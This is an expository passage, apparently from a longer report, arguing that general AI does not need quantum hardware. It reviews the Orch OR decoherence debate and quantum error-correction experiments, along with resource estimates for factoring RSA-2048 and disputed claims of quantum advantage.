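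Hagan and colleagues agreed that a neuron could not be in a superposition of firing and not firing, and said that no current theory required it. But they objected that the kink was not part of Orch OR. Tegmark had assumed a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometers apart, whereas in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in each tubulin shift by only about their own width, which is about ten million times less. With this and some smaller corrections, they calculated that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also noted that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

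| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| The same, recalculated for Orch OR (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with shielding by a gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Gravitational collapse with a billion tubulins | 0.5 |

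The objection about the kink is fair, but the new numbers do not make the theory workable. The recalculation appears to use the electrical properties of a single tubulin, while the half-second collapse needs a billion of them in superposition together, and large superpositions generally decay faster than small ones. Even so, the result is thousands of times too short. To reach a tenth of a second, the defenders have to assume that a protein gel forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps out disturbances for hundreds of nanometers. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but did not think Tegmark had ruled out every kind of quantum brain.

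### What would the brain use it for?

Koch and Hepp (2006) argued in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* that neurons can exchange only classical information (quoted in Jedlicka, 2017, *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis*). Signals pass between neurons as thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and along them as currents of thousands of ions, and both processes destroy coherent quantum states. This doesn't rule out a quantum computation inside a single neuron, since quantum computers also output ordinary bits. But Orch OR's half-second superposition covers about a thousand neurons, so it would need some other way to spread between them.

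Litt and colleagues doubt that quantum mechanics can explain thought. Microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, so a theory that bases consciousness on them has to explain why plants such as carrots are not conscious. A quantum brain would also need a biological form of quantum error correction, which engineers achieve only with elaborate schemes. Brains show no sign of being good at the things quantum computers do well, such as factoring large numbers. Litt and colleagues compare explaining thought by quantum mechanics to explaining a bird's flight by the atomic bonds in its feathers. The bonds are necessary, but the shape and stiffness of the wing explain the flight.

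Hameroff replied, in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer*, that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary neural computation. But he doubted that neural computation alone could explain gamma synchrony, a coordinated brain rhythm that may be a sign of consciousness. Another defense of a quantum brain, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), has the same title as Tegmark's paper. It accepts rapid decoherence and builds a theory of mind on it, and states that its quantum effects are not the ones that quantum computers use.

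Biologists have since found signs of quantum effects in warm living things. Jedlicka's examples include photosynthesis and the magnetic compass of birds, though he says direct evidence in neurons is still missing. He also suggests that chaotic activity in the brain could amplify tiny quantum fluctuations until they affect behavior. That seems possible, but the fluctuations would only help determine which of several possible thoughts occurs. A classical computer with a source of random numbers can do something very similar.

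Koch has since begun to test the idea himself. According to the Allen Institute's *Quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* (2024), he remains skeptical but is working with researchers at Google Quantum AI on a theory that consciousness arises when a superposition forms. In 2018, a Chinese team found that chemically identical forms of xenon with different nuclear spins had different anesthetic effects in mice. Koch and his collaborators are trying to reproduce this in flies and lab-grown human brain cells. A positive result would be a remarkable finding about anesthesia and consciousness, but it would not show that the brain needs quantum effects to learn or reason, which are the abilities general AI has to match.

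### Learning as a hard optimisation problem

The argument from optimisation grew out of a simpler idea, that general AI would need far more computing power, and does not depend on how the brain works. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked the arrival of superintelligence to growth in computing power, with quantum technology as one possible source. Superintelligence here means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) based its forecasts on the exponential growth of computing. Quantum computers might continue that growth once transistors cannot shrink any further, but so might using more ordinary chips.

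Hartmut Neven, a computer vision specialist at Google, made a stronger claim. In 2008, he and two D-Wave researchers, Geordie Rose and William Macready, wrote that many AI problems are naturally NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Human-level ability would therefore often require machines that can handle formally intractable problems. Their example was recognizing an object by matching two images of it. Software finds distinctive points in both images and lists the pairs that might correspond. Each pair i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the program accepts the match and 0 if it rejects it. The best set of matches is the one that minimises

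E = Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

A good match has a negative aᵢ, which lowers the total, and two contradictory matches have a positive bᵢⱼ, which raises it. D-Wave's chips took problems in this form, with the aᵢ as the biases of the loops and the bᵢⱼ as the connections between them. The 28-qubit image-matching demonstration of November 2007 came out of this collaboration.

In a second paper in 2008, Neven's group applied the method to training. Their classifier, a program that sorts images into two groups, took a weighted vote of many simple detectors. If each weight can take only a few values, choosing the best weights becomes the same kind of minimisation problem. The group had no quantum computer large enough to solve it, so they used a search program on a classical one. The resulting classifiers beat a standard method. In December 2009, Neven announced a car detector trained on a D-Wave chip and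 said it performed better than those his team had trained with classical solvers. Three years later, neural networks trained on ordinary graphics chips overtook this approach to image recognition.

Neven also applied these ideas to the brain. The abstract of his 2007 Google talk, in Let's Play Index's *Quantum Computing Day 3*, presents pattern recognition on a quantum computer as a clue to which problems the brain may solve by quantum processes.

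Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computing company IonQ, made both arguments in a 2020 interview, VentureBeat's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*. According to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO*, he thought strong AI, another name for general AI, was probably quantum mechanical because nature is. He said the brain is electrochemical and classical computers could not simulate its chemistry "even after a million years". He added that machine learning is largely optimisation, which quantum computers generally excel at. When asked whether the two fields were a good match, he said, "I haven't spent enough time to really understand it."

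The most ambitious recent version is Spiropulu and Neven's *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026). They compare hard optimisation to searching for a needle in a haystack, and say that machine learning struggles with such searches while quantum computers can find better solutions in a given time. They predict that AI will have become quantum AI by the field's centenary in the mid-2050s. They also propose that consciousness has a quantum basis, so their essay too combines the two arguments.

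Most of these people work for companies that build quantum computers. IonQ sells access to its machines as a service, and TIME reported that it became the first publicly traded quantum computing company under Chapman. His successor, Niccolo de Masi, also says that quantum computing will determine the future of AI, according to The Korea Daily's *IonQ CEO says quantum computing will reshape AI and national security*. Neven runs Google's quantum laboratory, and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking start-up. These financial interests are a reason to look closely at the step from "learning is optimisation" to "learning needs a quantum computer", though they don't make these people wrong, and Google has at least as much money at stake in classical AI.

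### Why training does not need the exact optimum

Training a neural network is indeed an optimisation problem. The quantity to minimise is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The usual method, gradient descent, changes every parameter θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss L, and repeats this many times:

new θ = θ − η × (slope of L with respect to θ)

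Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The method does not guarantee the lowest possible loss, which can be extremely hard to find. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. If useful learning required the exact optimum, Neven's 2008 argument would be strong.

But developers care about how well the network handles examples it has not seen, and the loss on the training examples is only a stand-in for that. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly on a straight line, each with some random error. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, so its training loss is zero, the exact optimum. But the curve may swing up and down between the points, and a straight line with a higher loss will usually predict the next measurement better. Neven's group found something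 similar in 2008, when classifiers restricted to coarse weights often did better on new examples.

Very small improvements in the loss may also mean nothing. If a classifier gets 90% of 10,000 test images right, the statistical uncertainty in that figure is about 0.3 percentage points, so a 0.1-point gain from a better optimiser could be luck.

Training a neural network differs from searching for a needle in a haystack, where a wrong guess gives no clue to the needle's location. At almost every setting of the network's parameters, the slope of the loss shows which small changes would help, and large networks have a great many settings that work well. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks trained with ordinary gradient descent could learn their training images perfectly even when the labels were random. Developers of large language models usually stop training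 while the loss is still falling, because they have used up their computing budget.

Much of reasoning doesn't require finding the best possible answer. Choosing a move in chess or Go is a form of optimisation, but a program can win by finding better moves than its opponent. AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016 on classical chips, even though nobody has worked out perfect play for Go. Spiropulu and Neven think a quantum AI might one day beat a classical one at these games.

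Some problems need an exact answer. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of factoring a 2,048-bit number, which they say would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. But no human can factor such a number either, so a machine could match people at nearly all intellectual work without being able to do it.

### What AI on classical chips has shown

Chapman said in 2020 that early attempts to reach strong AI with artificial neural networks had achieved "very limited success". The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks, all trained on classical chips. They hold conversations, write software and contribute to research in mathematics, the field Penrose used to argue that computers lack something. They do this without simulating the chemistry of a neuron. Spiropulu and Neven themselves attribute the progress mainly to better classical hardware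 and large datasets.

This does not strictly refute Penrose, because a program that proves many theorems may still be unable to establish everything a mathematician can. Nor does it prove that classical machines will reach general AI, since they could still fail to match some human ability. But the claim that AI needs quantum hardware has become much harder to defend. Its supporters would have to name a task that people do reliably but classical systems keep failing at, however much computing power they have, and show that a quantum process explains the difference. Neither Penrose's argument nor Neven's optimisation problems provide such a case. And if the brain works classically, as most neuroscientists believe, general intelligence already exists on classical hardware.

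Quantum computers could still help. An AI system might use one as a tool for factoring or chemistry, and a faster optimiser would be valuable even if it weren't necessary. Spiropulu and Neven say that quantum computers can reach equally good approximate solutions in quadratically fewer steps for many optimisation problems, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. They acknowledge that researchers have established speedups greater than quadratic only for very specific problems. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages matter in practical machine learning, and say that testing this will have to wait for quantum computers that can handle datasets of a useful size.

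## From noisy qubits to reliable ones

Testing quantum machine learning at a useful size requires a machine that can run for a long time without an error. Nobody expects physical gates to become a million times more reliable, so such a machine will have to rely on error correction. Since 2024, error correction has begun to work on superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and trapped ions.

### How error correction works

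An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't, because quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state, and reading the qubits to count the votes would destroy the superposition. It can instead spread the amplitudes of one qubit over several qubits and check whether those qubits still agree, without revealing their values.

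The smallest example uses three qubits:

1. Encode. The qubit to protect has amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1. Two gates link it to two fresh qubits, so that the three together have an amplitude of 0.6 for 000 and 0.8 for 111.
2. Measure the syndrome. Suppose noise flips the middle qubit. The amplitudes are now 0.6 for 010 and 0.8 for 101. The machine checks whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match, using extra qubits that pick up only the answers. Both answers are "no", for 010 and 101 alike, so the check leaves the 0.6 and the 0.8 intact. Engineers call this set of answers the syndrome.
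3. Decode. A program on an ordinary computer works out the likeliest cause. Two noes point to the middle qubit, a single no points to the qubit at that end, and two yeses mean that nothing has flipped.
4. Correct. The machine flips the middle qubit back. Often the control software just makes a note of the flip and allows for it when it reads later results.

If two qubits flip in the same round, the decoder corrects the wrong qubit and the code fails. When each qubit flips with probability p, the code fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. A flip rate of 1% therefore gives a failure rate of about 0.03%, and a flip rate of 0.1% gives about three in a million.

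Real codes are larger, partly because qubits also suffer phase flips, which reverse the sign of one amplitude and which the three-qubit code cannot detect. Checking for both kinds of flip is enough to correct smaller errors too. A gate that rotates a qubit slightly too far leaves it in a superposition of "no error" and "full flip", and measuring the syndrome forces it into one or the other. A quantum computer can therefore repair an amplitude that has drifted slightly, even though nobody knows its correct value.

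The checks can also be wrong, so the machine repeats them many times, and the decoder searches for the errors that most plausibly explain the full record of results.

### The threshold and the suppression factor

Adding qubits gives a code more protection but also more places for errors to occur. A larger code has fewer logical errors only if the physical error rate p is below a certain value, called the threshold. The introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding above the threshold as self-defeating. For the surface code, the most widely used design, the guide gives an upper limit of about 10.9% on the threshold in an idealised model of noise. The practical threshold is nearer 1%, because each check takes several gates and a measurement, any of which can fail.

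The code distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information unnoticed. A distance-3 code can repair one error, a distance-5 code two, and a distance-7 code three. In general, a code fails when about (d + 1)/2 errors happen together, so the logical error rate follows the rule

logical error rate ∝ (p / threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

Raising the distance d by two divides the logical error rate by threshold/p, the suppression factor, usually written Λ. If the physical error rate p is half the threshold, Λ is 2, and cutting the logical error rate a millionfold takes 20 such steps, compared with six if Λ is 12. Because the number of qubits grows with the square of the distance, a modest improvement in the hardware can greatly reduce the number of qubits needed.

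### Google's Willow

In December 2024, Google presented Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) describes what the team considered the first definitive demonstration of a processor below the threshold.

The surface code lays qubits out in a square grid, and each check involves only neighboring qubits. A distance-d code has d² data qubits, which hold the information, and d² − 1 measure qubits, which carry out the checks. A distance-7 code therefore has 49 data qubits and 48 measure qubits. The team used four more qubits to deal with leakage, in which a qubit slips into an energy level that is neither 0 nor 1. For comparison, they ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the same chip. Each code stored a known state for up to 250 rounds of checks, and the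 team then read it out to see whether it had survived.

The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each step in distance and reached 0.143% per round at distance 7, which is still about one failure every 700 rounds. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, longer than the 119 microseconds of the best physical qubit on the chip.

Two further experiments on a 72-qubit chip bear on whether this can scale. One tested whether the decoder could keep up with rounds that take 1.1 microseconds each. Some logical gates depend on earlier results, so a slow decoder would build up a backlog that eventually stalls the computation. At distance 5, the decoder kept pace for a million rounds, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. The suppression factor was 2.0, slightly below the 2.18 that a slower, more accurate decoder achieved afterwards.

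The other experiment looked for rare errors by running a distance-29 repetition code for 20 billion rounds. This code is a longer version of the three-qubit example and guards against one kind of flip at a time. The error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighboring qubits at once, and the team did not know why. The scaling rule depends on errors being mostly independent, so a larger code does little against such bursts.

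Based on Willow's figures, a logical qubit with one error in a million rounds would need a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits, which the team called resource-intensive. They also noted that halving the physical error rate would make the same logical qubit about 10,000 times better.

### The 448-atom machine

In November 2025, a Harvard-led group reported a comparable result with up to 448 neutral atoms. Focused laser beams, called optical tweezers, hold the atoms in place and can bring any two together for a gate. This allows codes whose checks connect distant qubits, which are difficult to wire together on a flat chip.

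*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent atom experiments ran at a physical error rate of half the threshold, which corresponds to a suppression factor of about 2, like Willow's. The experiments also demonstrated every kind of logical operation a general computation needs, whereas Google's experiment only stored information.

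The drawback is that these machines are slow. An atomic gate takes around 200 nanoseconds, but the machine then has to move atoms or read them out, and a round of checks took several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. The experimenters had not tried to make it fast, though. Other groups have trapped arrays of about 6,100 atoms but have not yet computed with them.

### Quantinuum's Helios

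*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest suppression factor so far. The result comes from Helios, a machine built by the American company Quantinuum that uses 98 barium ions. The experiment used the color code, which places data qubits at the corners of a honeycomb pattern inside a triangle. Each cell of the honeycomb gives one check for bit flips and one for phase flips. A distance-d color code needs (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits, compared with d² for the surface code.

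Each run stored a state for 20 rounds. The results were as follows:

| Distance | Data qubits | Qubits including checks | Runs | Failures | Logical errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The fitted suppression factor is 12, with a likely range of 10 to 15. The rate of five errors per million is based on just three failures, so the true rate could easily be between three and nine per million. Even nine per million is far below Google's best. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives the previous record as 772 errors per million rounds, also on Willow.

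Much of the improvement came from a new way of dealing with leakage. A barium ion has six energy levels close to the two that represent 0 and 1, and an ion stuck in one of those six spoils every gate it takes part in. Laser pulses now push such ions back while the machine is cooling them anyway, so the repair adds no time. This method lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

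A month earlier, a test of a different code on the same machine had shown the trade-off between size and reliability. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes this "Helix" code, which needs only ten data qubits per logical qubit at distance 6. Increasing the distance from 3 to 6 reduced errors by a factor of 4.5, but the Helix code's error rate was about ten times that of the color code at distance 7.

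#### From memory to computation

The record is for memory, but a computer must also operate on what it stores. Lavasani and colleagues tested simple operations between two logical qubits at distance 5 and found about seven errors per 100,000 operations. That is about twice the error rate of memory at the same distance, which was 3.8 per 100,000 rounds. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing New Scientist, correctly described the operations as roughly ten times worse than the record memory, but that memory ran at distance 7. Two logical qubits at distance 7 would take 146 ions, more than Helios has.

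The operations were also Clifford gates, which are easy for a color code because it can carry them out by doing much the same thing to every physical qubit in a block. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a quantum computer needs at least one other type, usually the T gate. To apply a T gate, the machine has to prepare a separate qubit in a magic state, purify it, and use it up. Lavasani and colleagues say this is the main part still to be demonstrated. They also decoded all their data after the experiment, while T gates require decoding during the computation. Their faster decoders seem able to do this, but with a lower suppression factor of 7 or 8.

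Steven Flammia, a Virginia Tech physicist who was not involved in the work, told New Scientist that it was not yet clear whether the error rates would stay this low during more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA.

Ions are slow as well. The fastest decoder took about a third of a millisecond per round at distance 7, and the team described their decoders as ten times faster than the rounds, which suggests that each round takes several milliseconds. If a machine had 100 logical qubits, each with one error in a trillion rounds, it would complete ten billion rounds on average before an error. That would take about a year at 3 milliseconds per round, compared with three hours at Willow's speed. An ion machine therefore needs much more time, or many more qubits working in parallel, to do the same amount of computation.

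### How many qubits for one error in a trillion?

Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 30,000 physical qubits. Known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist. The projection is easy to check by starting at five errors in a million and dividing by 12 at every step:

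| Distance | Logical errors per round | Data qubits per logical qubit | Data qubits for 100 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 | 3,700 |
| 11 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 91 | 9,100 |
| 15 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 169 | 16,900 |
| 19 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 271 | 27,100 |
| 21 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 331 | 33,100 |

Distance 19 narrowly misses the target and distance 21 meets it, so the company's figure of 30,000 is about right for data qubits. The answer doesn't depend much on the exact suppression factor. Distance 21 is still enough with a factor of 10, and the faster decoders would require distance 23 and about 40,000 data qubits.

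But this total leaves out the qubits used for checking. Counting them, Helios used 73 qubits for its distance-7 code instead of 37. At distances 19 and 21, the full count would be 541 and 661 per logical qubit, or 54,000 to 66,000 for a hundred logical qubits. An ion machine could use fewer by moving the same checking ions from place to place, but that would make it even slower. The magic states for T gates would also take up qubits.

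A more serious doubt is whether the trend continues, since the calculation extends it by six or seven more steps from three observed failures. Google's hourly bursts of errors became visible only once the error rate fell to around one in ten billion, and nobody has tested Helios near that level.

The same calculation for Willow starts at an error rate of 0.143% and divides by 2.14 at each step. It takes 28 steps to reach one in a trillion, which means distance 63. Each logical qubit would then need 2 × 63² − 1 = 7,937 physical qubits, and a hundred would need about 794,000. Quantinuum's figure for a competing superconducting machine is around 900,000, thirty times its figure of 30,000 for ions. That ratio seems to overstate the ion machine's advantage, because only the 900,000 seems to include the checking qubits. When both figures include them, the ion machine is about twelve to fifteen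 times smaller.

The gap could also close quickly. If Google halved its physical error rate, the suppression factor would double to about 4.3 and the distance-7 error rate would fall sixteenfold. Distance 33 would then be enough, and the machine would need about 218,000 qubits instead of 794,000.

### Breaking RSA as a yardstick

A quantum computer with a hundred logical qubits would be small. The best-studied task for a large one is breaking a common form of RSA encryption by factoring a 2,048-bit number, which takes billions of reliable operations. Researchers have worked out the computing resources this requires in far more detail than for most other tasks.

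Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits connected only to their neighbors, one gate error in a thousand, and one microsecond per round of error correction. Their circuit had about 6,200 logical qubits and three billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and like a T gate, it uses up magic states.

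With the same assumptions about hardware, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, got the number down to under a million. Three changes made this possible. The arithmetic now keeps only an approximate running total and works with remainders modulo many small primes, so about 1,400 logical qubits are enough. Most of these sit idle at any moment, and Gidney packs them into a denser code that takes 430 physical qubits each instead of 1,352. Finally, a cheaper way to make magic states frees up space. The total is:

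| Part of the machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|
| 1,280 idle logical qubits at 430 each | 550,400 |
| 131 active logical qubits at 1,352 each | 177,112 |
| Area for magic states and computing | 170,352 |
| Total | 897,864 |

One run takes 12 hours, and the method needs about nine runs, so the whole job takes around five days. The 2019 design uses 160 million qubit-hours and the 2025 design uses 107 million. Gidney got most of the reduction in qubits by accepting a longer running time, and the number of Toffoli gates rose to 6.5 billion.

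Gidney assumes better hardware than Willow and reaches the required logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per round at distance 25. With Willow's measured suppression factor, that rate would require distance 81 and ten times as many physical qubits per active logical qubit. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) gives a median estimate for RSA-2048 of about 4.6 times the conventional figure at the error rates superconducting machines actually have, with a 90% interval spanning a factor of forty. Close to the threshold, a small change in the physical error rate greatly changes the size of the code.

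#### The lower estimates of 2026

Gidney saw no way to cut the number tenfold again without changing the assumptions about hardware. In 2026, several groups changed them.

In *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), Webster, Berent and colleagues at the Australian company Iceberg Quantum estimate that the task would take under 100,000 qubits and about a month. They assume the same gate errors and speed as Gidney but replace the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (QLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block and use checks that link qubits some distance apart. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google's researchers pointed out that each qubit would need ten connections instead of four, on a chip that could no longer be flat. Nobody had simulated the codes extensively or found efficient decoders for them. The Google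 team thought a simpler chip with half a million qubits would probably be easier to build than a Pinnacle machine that could do the same task with fewer than 100,000.

Long-range connections are easier to make with atoms. One code in the study by Cain and colleagues holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, fewer than four data qubits per logical qubit. They conclude that 11,000 to 14,000 atoms could break RSA-2048, but the run would take years. About 102,000 atoms could do it in 97 days. These times assume one millisecond per round, several times faster than in the experiments described above. All nine authors have a position at Oratomic, a company in the field. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) instead uses six linked processors and a separate memory.

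The lowest qubit count with a short running time comes from the French company Alice & Bob. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate 22,593 physical qubits and a running time of 3.14 days. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores 0 and 1 as two opposite oscillations of a microwave field. Increasing the field's energy makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only somewhat more common, so the error-correcting code can be designed mainly to correct phase flips. The estimate assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months would be far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval is only about an hour, they estimate 45,000 qubits.

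| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Main demand on the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% gate errors on a very large flat chip |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same on a smaller chip |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | ten connections per qubit |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | atoms with one round per millisecond |
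| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | about 100 years between bit flips |

The lower qubit counts don't necessarily make the machine easier to build, especially if the hardware is slow. If a round takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, Webster and colleagues' design needs between 2.7 and 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month, depending on the error rate.

Still, the estimates have come down much faster than the machines have grown, and this may continue. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) cuts the gate count further with circuits found by language models, though these need about twice as many logical qubits as Gidney's. Anyone who looks only at hardware progress will overestimate how far away a useful machine is.

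### Company plans for 2029

Several companies have chosen 2029 as the year for a large error-corrected machine. These are plans, and the companies' records differ.

In a press release, Quantinuum (2026) says it expects its universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029. The company's 2024 roadmap scheduled Helios for 2025, and it arrived that year. But the next steps are much larger. Helios has 98 qubits, up from 56 in its predecessor, and the same roadmap schedules a 192-qubit machine for 2027. A machine that matched the projection of 100 logical qubits would need 300 times as many ions as Helios, even without counting the checking qubits.

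Google said in 2021 that it aimed to build a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. It reached the second of the six milestones on its roadmap in 2023. The third is a logical qubit with one error in a million rounds, and Willow's best error rate is still several hundred times higher.

IBM announced in 2025 that a machine called Starling would run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits in 2029. In 2020 it promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for the following three years, and it delivered each on schedule. It later dropped a plan to reach more than 4,000 qubits in 2025 and focused on error rates instead. It has since run an experiment on 70 logical qubits with the University of Chicago.

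A target for reliable gates is harder to meet than one for qubits. Starling would still be too small to break RSA with Gidney's method, which needs seven times as many logical qubits and at least 65 times as many gates.

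## What demonstrations of quantum advantage have shown

A quantum computer can outperform classical computers on some tasks without error correction. Since 2019, several teams have used noisy machines with 50 to 100 qubits for calculations that, by the teams' own estimates, would take the best classical computers years or longer. Physicists use the term quantum advantage when a quantum device does a defined task that no known classical method can do with feasible resources. The task does not have to be useful, and most of the tasks chosen so far have not been.

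### What an experiment has to establish

In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) counts a demonstration as quantum advantage only if the experimenters specify a task in advance and program the device to carry it out. This excludes physical processes that are merely hard to simulate, such as a splash of water, where no computer can calculate exactly where every drop will go. He also requires that the gap between quantum and classical running times widen as the problem grows, and that no existing classical machine can do the task.

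That last requirement is hard to establish because experimenters can only estimate how long the best classical method they know would take. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, call a quantum lead a "pseudoadvantage" if it disappears once someone finds a classical method that everyone had overlooked.

The experimenters also need a way to check the answer. Factoring would be ideal, because anyone can multiply the factors, but today's machines are far too small to factor a number that classical computers can't. For most other tasks, a problem too hard for a classical computer to solve is also too hard for it to check. One way around this is a "peaked" circuit, designed so that one output string, known to the designer in advance, comes up unusually often. A quantum computer can find the string by running the circuit a few times. This is supposed to be much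 harder for a classical computer, but that is not guaranteed. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, a public list of claims and replies, includes a 49-qubit peaked circuit that IBM solved in about 14 minutes with a quantum computer and some classical processing. The company BlueQubit solved the same circuit in 40 minutes on a single graphics chip.

### D-Wave's annealers against ordinary computers

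Once D-Wave had machines with hundreds of qubits, physicists could test them properly. In 2014, Troels Rønnow and colleagues published *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, a study of the 503-qubit D-Wave Two. They gave it random problems of the kind its chip was built for, which involve finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many variables that are each 0 or 1. They compared it with simulated annealing, a program for ordinary computers that repeatedly tries small random changes and accepts fewer and fewer of those that raise the energy.

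Rønnow and colleagues looked at how running time grew with problem size, since a fast chip can be faster at one size without any quantum speedup. They found no speedup across the whole set of problems, and the results for selected subsets were inconclusive. They also found that the D-Wave machine's minimum running time of 20 microseconds could distort the comparison. Small problems needed less time than that, so their running times were inflated, and running time seemed to grow less steeply with problem size than it really did.

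In December 2015, Hartmut Neven's team at Google reported that a newer machine, the D-Wave 2X, was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on problems with 945 variables. The team had designed these problems to suit a quantum annealer. The variables came in tightly linked groups of eight, and reaching the best answer meant flipping whole groups. Simulated annealing flips one variable at a time, and the first few flips in a group raise the energy, so it usually gets stuck. A quantum annealer can tunnel, which means it can reach the better arrangement without climbing over the energy barrier in between.

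The classical method Google chose for comparison explains most of the gap. Google ran simulated annealing on a single processor core, but other classical programs avoid the trap by changing many variables together. Google acknowledged in its paper that such programs solved these problems faster than the D-Wave machine, so it could not claim a quantum speedup. The experiment was good evidence that tunneling helps an annealer, but most headlines reported only the factor of 100 million.

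In March 2025, D-Wave claimed a quantum advantage in simulating spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the interactions between neighboring spins favor conflicting alignments. Andrew King and colleagues simulated how these materials behave when conditions change quickly. D-Wave's machine, an annealer, is well suited to this because it is itself a collection of interacting spins. D-Wave said the machine took minutes, whereas the supercomputer Frontier would need nearly a million years and more electricity than the world uses in a year.

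That estimate was for one kind of tensor network, which stores a quantum state as many small linked tables instead of one list of 2ⁿ amplitudes. Two groups replied almost at once. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York and elsewhere used tensor networks better suited to two- and three-dimensional materials, and matched the annealer's accuracy on part of the problem. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo in Lausanne used a different method to simulate up to 128 spins on a three-dimensional lattice. D-Wave answered that neither group had covered the largest and most densely connected cases, so the dispute is now about how large and densely connected a problem must be for the annealer to have an advantage.

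### Google's random circuits

In 2019, Google used a chip with 53 superconducting qubits for a task called random circuit sampling. A random number generator picks a sequence of gates, and the quantum computer runs them and measures all the qubits, which gives a string of 53 bits. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce many strings with those probabilities.

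There are about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible strings, so even a million samples will hardly ever contain the same one twice, and nobody can check the probabilities by counting. Researchers use a score called linear cross-entropy instead:

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings obtained) − 1

Strings chosen at random have an average ideal probability of 1/2ⁿ, which gives a score of 0. A perfect quantum computer returns the likely strings more often and scores about 1. Google's machine scored about 0.002, roughly as if one string in 500 had come from a perfect machine and the rest were random. This low score is in line with the machine's error rates. Reading out a qubit went wrong about 4% of the time, so the chance of reading all 53 correctly was about 0.96⁵³, or 11%, before counting gate errors.

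The formula requires the ideal probabilities, which a classical computer supposedly can't calculate for the hard circuits. Google therefore measured the score on smaller and simplified circuits and extrapolated from those results.

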